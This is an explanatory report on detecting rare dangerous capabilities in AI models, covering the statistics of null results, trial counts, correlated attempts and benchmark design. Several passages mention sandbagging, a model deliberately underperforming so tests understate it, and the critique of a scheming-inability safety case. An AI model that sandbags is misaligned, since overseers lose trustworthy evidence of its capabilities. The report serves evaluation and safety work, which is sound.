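# Detecting rare, specific dangerous capabilities in AI models from few labelled examples

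## What makes a capability rare and its examples scarce

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or working with a pathogen. Developers and governments run these tests on general-purpose models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Release decisions rest partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even though the tests vary a good deal in quality and scope.

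Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually an average over the whole set. An average summarizes a broad ability such as reading comprehension reasonably well but a narrow skill poorly. Suppose a model has learned one laboratory technique or become skilled with one class of software flaw, and only a handful of questions among thousands call for that skill. Its answers to those few barely change the average. If no question calls for the skill, the score gives no information about it, and a model that looks harmless overall may still have it.

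### Capability, propensity and refusal

A capability is something a model can do when it is well prompted, given suitable tools and, where needed, fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples), whether or not it normally does so. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin give a philosophical version of this definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They borrow the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. For example, someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery still has that ability in a badly lit room, even though they may fail to show it there.

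*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a propensity as what a model tends to do. Two models with similar capabilities can score differently because their propensities differ. For example, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026), and an evaluator could mistake its low score for a lack of skill.

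Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model that refuses may still know the answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to pressure over several rounds of conversation, and how serious the output was when a model complied. These measures did not always move together. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on chemistry knowledge than on biology knowledge, yet it resisted pressure better in biology, scoring 97 out of 100 against 82 in chemistry. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one request in the first round and had complied in full by the fifth. In the most extreme case, 78.6% of turns came back empty, which *FUSE* attributes to filtering by the provider rather than to the model. Neither refusals nor empty responses are evidence of inability, and a test that counts refusals as inability will undercount dangerous capabilities.

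### From item to decision

An evaluation starts with an item, which is one question or task in the test suite. Elicitation turns the item into something the model can work on, through the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number and style of samples, and perhaps fine-tuning. The model then responds, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) labels the response as showing the capability or not. Finally, a decision rule turns the labels into a conclusion, for example "treat the model as capable if it solves three different items and an expert confirms each solution".

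*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotators, who label the items before the test, from evaluators, who judge the model's responses. When a skill is rare, either step can go wrong, because someone has to decide which items need the skill before anyone can judge whether a response shows it.

An evaluation can miss a capability that the model has at any step. The test suite may lack the relevant item, the prompt may be clumsy, the grader may miss a correct but unusual solution, or the scoring rule may average the success away. In each case the final report looks the same as one on a model without the capability. A success rate therefore always depends on the evaluation as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the same model gets a different result when evaluators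 change how they elicit, sample or score its responses, or which threat they consider. Published papers often omit some of these details. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI evaluation, found in its main count that 790 of 8,921 papers had all three of these faults: they tested a model well behind the frontier, omitted some detail of the elicitation, and drew conclusions about AI in general without a comparison.

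### Four shortages

A positive is a case in which the capability is present. The case may be an item, an attempt, a response or a model, and positives can be scarce at each level for different reasons.

Broad benchmarks contain few questions that require a specific dangerous capability because people write these benchmarks for other purposes. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The model marked 17 questions as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities and 31 as relevant to offensive cyber capabilities. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. The study left out coding benchmarks and did not examine specialist suites,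 so these counts provide little evidence about how many examples are available to a dedicated evaluator.

Specialist collections also contain few questions about specific hazards. Of the 3,773 multiple-choice questions that Jin and colleagues used for chemistry and biology, 304 address a specific hazard, and only 138 (3.7% of the full set) count as "enabling" or "direct". The rest cover prerequisite science. Of the 304, 265 are in chemistry and 39 in biology. Ranking the models on the 304 questions alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.93), though a different model came first. A general score is a fair guide where hazardous knowledge grows along with general science, but skills that do not grow with it are harder to detect.

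Successful attempts can be scarce even when the test includes the right item. A trial is one attempt whose outcome the evaluator counts, and a model may succeed in one trial and fail in the next nine. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, gives an example of such counting, though for harmful output rather than skill. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that graders rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, and on one of the four prompts only about half the samples were. Repeated attempts at one item are not independent trials, because they share whatever makes that item easy or hard.

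Expert labels are scarce because few people can tell a working procedure from a plausible one, and their time is expensive. Jin and colleagues had three domain experts, who agreed closely with one another. But the model that did most of the grading gave scores that were higher than the experts' by 23.8 points on defence and 18.4 on harm, both on 100-point scales. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

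Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 questions to check their model grader and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). That is respectable agreement for the labels as a whole, but the sample almost certainly included no CBRN questions, the category that matters most here. If the grader's own counts are roughly right, a sample of that size and make-up would contain about 0.05 CBRN questions on average.

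The scarcest examples are models known to have the capability. Evaluators want them as positive controls, which are models, items or transcripts known to contain the capability and used to check that a test detects it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but that almost none publish how often their tests detected the capability in them. For the worst capabilities, evaluators may not be able to build a reference model at all. Harding and Sharadin count the design of new pathogens among the skills that would be dangerous or unethical to train into a model.

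### Hits, misses and labels

A small table holds the four things that can happen when a grader labels a response, or when a whole test labels a model.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Cleared | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four ratios follow from it:

- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all cases: the share of cases that are positive before anyone tests anything.
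- Sensitivity, or recall = TP / (TP + FN): the share of true positives that the test or grader catches.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP): the share of true negatives that it correctly clears.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): the share of flagged cases that are true positives.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, so it depends on the base rate, and a good grader can still have poor precision when positives are rare. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is useless here because a grader that cleared every response without reading it would score very well.

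The way cases are labelled can also make examples of a capability scarcer. A multi-class scheme gives each case exactly one of several labels, so a response that shows two skills is labelled for only one of them, and the rarer skill may be the one left out. In the *FUSE* pipeline, for example, a small language model assigns each logged conversation or response to one risk category, or to a leftover category if it matches none. A multi-label scheme decides each label separately, so a case can receive any number of them. *Bench-2-CoP* labels every capability and every propensity that a question tests, and the 115,700 questions of MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, carry 126,733 labels in total.

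### A running example

In an invented example, a test suite has 1,200 items in 12 categories of 100. Twelve items, all in the same category, require a skill called capability C. A model can solve the other 1,188 without it. The evaluator gives the model ten attempts at each item.

Each item in the suite belongs to exactly one category, so the category is a multi-class label. Whether an item needs capability C is a separate yes-or-no label, which whoever runs the suite may not have recorded.

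### Why a success shows more than a failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. When a model fails a task, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have failed to elicit it, and they have no principled way to know whether their elicitation was as good as it could be. Further training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model could later turn the failure into a success.

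Their best evidence comes from a single model tested under two set-ups. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding (the software that provides a model's tools and organises its steps), and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the comparison still shows that evaluators who stopped after the initial test would have badly underestimated the model.

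A success shows that a model has a capability only if it can be reproduced, preferably on new items. Harding and Sharadin point out that a program emitting random text would eventually produce any correct answer, and that a model told to reply "57" to everything gets 23 + 34 right. A model may also have memorised the solution. They add that, for a few harms, a single occurrence may be worrying enough whatever its cause.

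Bayes' rule explains the asymmetry between positive and null results. If the whole evaluation counts as one test of one model, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). A null result, in which nobody observes a success, multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.999, a success raises the odds 500-fold, while a null result only halves them. Evaluators can push specificity close to 1 by repeating and inspecting a success, but sensitivity depends on successes they have not seen.

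A test that fails to elicit a capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it, and Kaur objects to treating such failures as worthless. When harmful output is common enough, finding none can be stronger evidence than finding some. If the question is whether the rate of harmful output is 1% or 0.5%, finding none in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. Barnett and Thiergart are still right that no number of failures proves a capability is absent. We can calculate how much the failures lower the probability only if someone has measured how often the test succeeds on models that have the capability. For a rare capability, that measurement is usually missing, and the number of trials required rises steeply.

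For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart describe a partial solution. Evaluators need to find only the capabilities an attacker could draw out, and they may have advantages over the attacker, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training. They lose these advantages if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them. The advantages also help little against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Google DeepMind made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, based on the claim that its model was unable to scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the test results are lower bounds on the model's capability, not trustworthy evidence of incapability, because the model could have been sandbagging.

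The lower-bound view is now "a commonplace", according to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), which adds that the grader also has limits. If a grader cannot tell an expert's answer from a fluent imitation, its pass does not show which one the model gave, and more elicitation will not fix this. That pass also looks the same as one from a competent grader.

Making the test items harder does not remove the asymmetry either. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk on tests he worked on with a team at Anthropic, remarks that it is easy to invent a task that would be frightening if someone succeeded at it, such as guessing a password from looking at a person. Failing such a task does not show that a model is harmless. A null result is therefore useful only with a detection limit, which is the lowest rate or level of the capability that the test would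 have found with a stated probability.

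## How many trials a claim of absence needs

No number of failed trials can establish that a model lacks a capability, because a different elicitation method might succeed. Evaluators can test the narrower claim that the model's success rate is below a stated threshold, p0, for a given elicitation method, type of item and grader. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, abstract on the ICML 2026 website) treats this claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the true success rate is at least p0, and rejects that assumption only if so few of n independent trials succeed that the result would be rare at a true rate of p0.

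The threshold for a safe success rate should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts and needs only one to work succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^1000, where p is the model's success rate per attempt. Keeping that probability below 10% requires p to be below about 1 in 9,500. If the attacker can make only ten attempts, the same 10% limit requires p to be below about 1 in 95.

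### The bound after zero successes

Let p be the model's true success rate. Each independent trial fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 in the medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons with more than 30 patients, for complications they had not yet seen. With fewer patients, the exact formula is better. In the running example, one failed attempt at each of the 12 items that need capability C gives an exact bound of 22%, while the rule of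 three gives 25%.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of trials, all of them failures, that a claim needs.

| Claim: success rate below | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To conclude that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 28,400 failures in a row. The evaluator needs about 28 trials for each of the attacker's attempts, whatever the attacker's budget, because the same formula applies to both.

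The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 1 in 100, 299 trials would contain no success about 5% of the time. Saying that the rate is below 1 in 100 with 95% probability requires a prior, a view of how likely each rate was before the test. Priors that look neutral can give different limits. After 300 failures, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely puts the 95% limit at 0.99%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts it at 0.64%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for using real background knowledge instead, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in a later decision. That is good advice where background knowledge exists. For a capability that nobody has yet seen in a model, the exact bound at least lets readers start from the same number and add their own prior.

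To claim a rate below 1 in 100, an evaluator needs more trials if any successes are allowed, with 473 for one success and 628 for two. The rule of three has no equally simple form for these cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule also becomes too pessimistic when someone combines several of its bounds, because the caution in each one compounds.

### Intervals for small samples

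Most published error bars for language models are based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a normal curve. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). With no successes, the observed rate and the square root are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if twelve failures were enough to prove that the model never succeeds.

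*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked such intervals on simulated tests with known success rates, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The intervals do much worse than that average when a skill is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 100, 37% of tests with 100 trials contain no successes, and the interval misses the true rate in every one of them.

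The normal formula is still inaccurate when there are a few successes. In the Claude 2 data described earlier, with 4 flagged prompts out of 328, Kaur gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The normal formula gives 0.03% to 2.41%, which is too low at both ends.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, because they consider the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval too wide in practice. For a claim of absence, however, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. After 12 failures in 12 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 18%, but a model with that success rate would fail all 12 trials about 9% of the time, nearly twice the 5% error the evaluator meant to accept. In 1997, Jovanovic and Zalenski advised emergency physicians to use exact intervals for rare events, according to *Confidence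 intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). That advice seems right here too.

### What a null result is worth as evidence

A bound limits the success rate, but it does not tell a decision-maker how far to change their mind. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio: the probability of a null result if the rate is unacceptably high (pu), divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable (ps). Her paper concerns rates of harmful output, and the same mathematics applies to successes at a task. All n trials fail with probability (1 − pu)^n in one case and (1 − ps)^n in the other, so the ratio is

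Λ = [(1 − pu) / (1 − ps)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds of an unacceptable rate by Λ. For small rates, Λ is close to e^(−n(pu − ps)), so it depends almost entirely on the difference between the numbers of successes that the two rates predict. Kaur sets ps at half of pu because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts and a pu of 1 in 1,000, the two rates predict 0.52 and 0.26 successes, so Λ is 0.77 and a null result lowers the odds of an unacceptable rate by only 23%.

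To cut the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pu) / (1 − ps)] ≈ −ln τ / (pu − ps)

If N is the largest number of trials that anyone can afford, the same expression gives a lowest workable rate. With r = ps / pu, it is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size can even halve the odds that the capability is present, however varied its prompts. Kaur does not claim that any particular chemical or biological capability is this rare, because hardly anyone has measured the rates.

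The cost of a mistake sets τ. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs L times as much as delaying a safe one. Releasing it is then the better choice only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds O multiplied by Λ, the required ratio is

τ = 1 / (L × O)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The evaluator then needs 915 trials if pu is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. For a pu of 1 in 1,000, the count rises to about 13,800 if a miss is instead 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and falls to about 4,800 if only the prior odds change, to 1 to 9. Two evaluators who agree on every test result can therefore reasonably disagree about whether there were enough trials, because they may differ on the prior odds or on how bad a miss is.

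Kaur's counts also depend on her choice of comparison. 299 failures cut the odds of a 1-in-100 success rate twentyfold if the alternative is a rate of zero, but only 4.5-fold if the alternative is 1 in 200. Zero is often the right alternative for a narrow skill that a model either has or lacks, and the number of trials needed is then about half of hers.

### Eight suites measured against these numbers

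Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used safety suites. She assumed the same harm rates for every suite, taken from published estimates, and used only the number of prompts from the suites themselves. The results therefore describe what tests of a given size could show. They don't measure any model or rank the suites by quality. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest, for example, uses safe prompts to find out whether a model refuses too much.

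She first calculated how often a test would detect the difference between a model that produces harmful output in 1% of cases and one that does so in 0.5%. XSTest, with 250 prompts, would detect it 14.9% of the time, AdvBench, a common set of 520 adversarial prompts, 22.6% of the time, and a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench 59.3% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a suite would need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

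Putting an upper bound on a single model's harm rate is easier. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but none has enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A model with that true rate would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

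Developers seldom publish enough information for a reader to calculate such a bound. Kaur looked at nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another.

### Stopping early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential probability ratio test, which lets evaluators stop as soon as the answer is clear. The test updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and ends when the ratio crosses a limit. They report that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In their abstract, they also give corrections for testing several capabilities at once and state, without naming them, that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds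 their policy claims implied.

The saving cannot come from lowering the counts in the table above. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100 fails 298 trials in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so any rule that certifies absence after 298 or fewer failures exceeds the 5% error rate it is meant to guarantee. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general, including for evaluators who choose each trial based on earlier ones.

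A sequential test can, however, need fewer trials than a fixed test that allows for an occasional success. Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a success rate of 1 in 100, with at least a 90% chance of doing so when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A fixed test needs 473 trials and tolerates one success. The sequential test tracks the likelihood of the results at 1 in 1,000 divided by their likelihood at 1 in 100. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and the evaluator rules out 1 in 100 when the ratio reaches 20. With no successes this takes 332 trials, which is 30% fewer than 473 but more than the 299 needed by a fixed test that tolerates no successes. Each success divides the ratio by ten, which takes about 255 further failures to offset.

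Stopping early without such a rule is a mistake. An evaluator might plan 299 trials, see one success, and then extend the test to 473 because a 473-trial design allows one. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100 would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, describes the same habit of extending a test that has not yet met its target. The error grows with every look at the data. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) illustrates this with an analyst who reruns an ordinary 5% test after each new observation and stops at the first rejection. An evaluator can still stop at the first success, because they then make no claim of absence.

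### When attempts are not independent

All these counts assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at one item are not independent. In the running example, ten failed attempts at each of the 12 relevant items give 120 failures, which put an upper bound of 2.5% on the average success rate on those 12 items. The bound does not apply to tasks that need capability C in general, because the evaluator has tested only 12 such tasks.

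The usual measure of dependence is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between items, with the rest coming from chance variation between attempts at the same item. At ρ = 0, repeated attempts are as good as new items. At ρ = 1, an item that fails once always fails, and repetition adds nothing. With m attempts per item, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

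1 + (m − 1)ρ

At ρ = 0.5 and m = 10, the factor is 5.5, so the 120 attempts are equivalent to about 22 independent ones and the bound rises to about 13%.

Kaur considers this calculation only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and doesn't give a true sample size. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread matches ρ. At ρ = 0.5 and an average success rate of p, the probability that all ten attempts on an item fail is (1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)…(1 − p/10). For twelve items, setting the twelfth power of that product to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of 8.3%. The table shows both methods for the 120 attempts.

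| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 13% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 18% | 13% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% | 22% |

The two methods differ by a few percentage points, but under either one the naive 2.5% is far too low once ρ is substantial. More attempts at the same items help only a little. At ρ = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 attempts per item lowers the bound from 13% to 12% under the design effect and from 8.3% to 4.8% under the beta-binomial model. Trying 120 separate items once each would give 2.5%. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for ordinary averages in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. When results vary much more between items than between repeated attempts at the same item, spending 400 attempts on 100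 items, four each, gives a standard error 68% lower than spending them on 10 items, 40 each.

An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a null result, because every item has the same outcome, so the value has to come from other data. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Pooled error bars that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. Zhou and colleagues used one fairly low sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary), and a higher one would probably lower the correlation.

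Mustahsan and colleagues made 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that use tools, and found correlations (ρ) from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. Correlations may be lower where successes are rare, but one model on 26 questions is weak evidence for this. For a capability nobody has observed, it seems prudent to report the bound at several values of ρ, including 1.

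Different items can also depend on one another, such as when one expert writes several variants of the same scenario. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from only 10. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the right score only about half the time. Data from 15 other questions predicted the increase well, so a pilot study can be used to estimate the correlation between items that share a source. But the effect depends heavily on what the items share, and Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software repository.

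In the extreme case of adaptive testing, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

### Tasks with several steps

Many dangerous tasks are chains of steps, and a model may never finish the whole chain in testing. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the model from a prepared state just before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a model's failures at every step imply about an attacker who keeps trying.

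The example task has four steps, with ten failures and no successes at each. At 97.5% confidence, these results are compatible with a success rate as high as about 8.8% at every step, or about 6 in 100,000 for four successes in a row. Count each try at a single step as one attempt. At that success rate, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the attacker keeps every step already passed. With a success rate of p per step and B attempts, the risk grows roughly as B × p^4 when failures erase progress and as (Bp)^4 / 24 when they do not.

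The same 40 failures can therefore support a useful claim or almost none, depending on whether an attacker can save their progress. A claim about a multi-step task has to specify this and the number of attempts. It also depends on the untested assumption that the model does no better at a step in real use than it did from the prepared state.

### How much a benchmark can establish

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from the lower-bound view that safeguards must go beyond the capabilities seen in tests, and that nobody can be certain how far beyond. Some critics go further and call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Kaur replies that their value depends on the rate in question. Suppose a test has 520 prompts and each rate is compared with one half as large. For rates above 1.33 in 1,000, finding no harmful outputs is then stronger evidence than finding one would be, while for lower rates it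 is weaker. A developer who uses AdvBench to test for a 1% rate of some type of harm, and finds nothing, can claim to have cut the odds of that rate tenfold. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any in developers' current published reports.

Her reply does not support the claim that a model "cannot" do something, and she does not suggest that it does. She puts the likelihood ratio of a null result at about 1 between a model that has a capability and one that lacks it under any elicitation, however many trials are run. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree with her on this. They mainly disagree with her about whether a bound on the success rate under one stated procedure is worth having. It is, provided the procedure resembles what an attacker would do.

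But her argument is less reassuring for rare and narrow capabilities than for common harms, because it concerns what a test can show at a given rate, and nobody knows the rate for these capabilities. Independent items are also scarce. Jin and colleagues used a collection with 39 questions on specific biological hazards. A model that failed 39 open-ended items of that kind, with one attempt at each, could still have a success rate of 7.4%. A bound of 1% takes 299 items, nearly as many as the 304 hazard questions they had for chemistry and biology combined.

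UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes a position between the two. It accepts an argument from inability for systems whose capabilities are low enough, if the developer also explains why the evaluation was sufficient, for instance with evidence against sandbagging and poor elicitation. Its confidence in such an argument falls as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger safeguards. This fits the statistics, because a model that fails every easy version of a task is a long way from the threshold, so a loose bound on its success at the hard version may be good enough. If the model passes the easy versions, the bound must be much tighter, and there are too few test items to establish it.

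For rates below the boundary, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on evidence other than benchmarks to certify safety. She adds that a procedure that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones moves the boundary. In her invented example, a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failed prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the original campaign.

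## Writing the test items and choosing the answer format

An evaluator who wants to rule out a success rate of 1 in 100 needs 299 independent items, and for most dangerous skills nobody has written that many. Because few experts are available to write items, evaluators also use harmless substitutes, parts of the task, and items that programs or models generate. The answer format determines how much an evaluator can learn from each item. A model with no relevant knowledge gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time by guessing, which makes a narrow skill hard to distinguish from luck.

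### Questions written by experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology. Experts in the field wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, but 172 require images, which leaves 107 for a text-only test.

For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection tested 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) three times each on those 107 questions. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, tied for third at 52%. Human experts scored 21.1%. With 107 questions, a score near 52% has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, so the order of the leading models is weak evidence of which is best.

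The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is closer to the hazard because its 100 questions concern pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, 31% is already above the median expert's score, even though the experts answered questions matched to their specialties.

A model that beats experts on questions may still be unable to help a novice complete the task. Reflection also asked 20 people without a science background to plan a hazardous laboratory project in five hours, half using Beam and half using a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against a 14-part rubric. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, though one plan written with Kimi K3 scored 56. The trial was small, and nobody tested any plan in a laboratory. A more skilled user might have done much better.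 Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high score on questions as a measure of what a novice could do.

Questions written by experts tend to cover too narrow a range. Specialists write about what they know and what fits into a question, and they often write several questions about one situation. World-Class Biology, a test of advanced biological reasoning, has 96 text questions based on 46 scenarios, so it probably provides less information than 96 independent questions would.

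Experts' past work can also supply items. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) drew 150 of its 1,912 biology research tasks from 100 published systematic reviews. The reviewers had already recorded why they excluded certain studies, and the model has to give the reason for an exclusion. Reusing these answers is much cheaper than commissioning new questions, but the reviews are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

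For most of their other literature questions, Laurent and colleagues hired biologists who had PhDs or were working towards them. Each question had to be answerable only from its own source document, and reviewers checked this over several rounds. That rule is worth copying in tests for a rare skill, because an item that a model can solve another way does not test the skill.

### Harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge

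Publishing a good question about a weapon can be dangerous, so the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge close to the hazardous kind. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry describe how an attacker might use a model, then write four-option questions on knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of what the attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more experts judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to release.

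The original 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each. The version in current use has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on stopping models from disclosing dangerous knowledge, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

Li and colleagues checked their public stand-in questions against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. They tested two models before and after unlearning, a form of training meant to remove specific knowledge. Each time, the model scored about the same on both sets. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions track hazardous biology knowledge as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they track any single skill. The training removed knowledge across the field, so both scores were likely to fall together.

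Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, but they argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. The second claim is doubtful for a narrow skill, because the smallest category in the original set has 15 questions, and mastering only that topic would raise a model's overall score by less than half a percentage point. Li and colleagues may also have deliberately left out the relevant knowledge, in which case even accurate scores for every category would not show whether a model has it.

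### Splitting a skill into steps

An evaluator can also test parts of the task separately, which helps to show where a model fails. Laurent and colleagues asked each of 101 questions about figures in research papers in three ways. The model either saw the figure, received the whole paper, or had to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell at each stage, so a low score on the hardest version is poor evidence that a model can't read a figure. This matters for dangerous skills because an attacker could find the paper and give it to the model.

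Laurent and colleagues also wrote 125 tasks on troubleshooting. For each task, an expert takes a working laboratory protocol, introduces an error that would clearly ruin the result, and asks what went wrong. The expert doesn't need to invent a protocol and already knows the right answer. The same method would work for a hazardous skill if the evaluator can find a harmless protocol that requires that skill.

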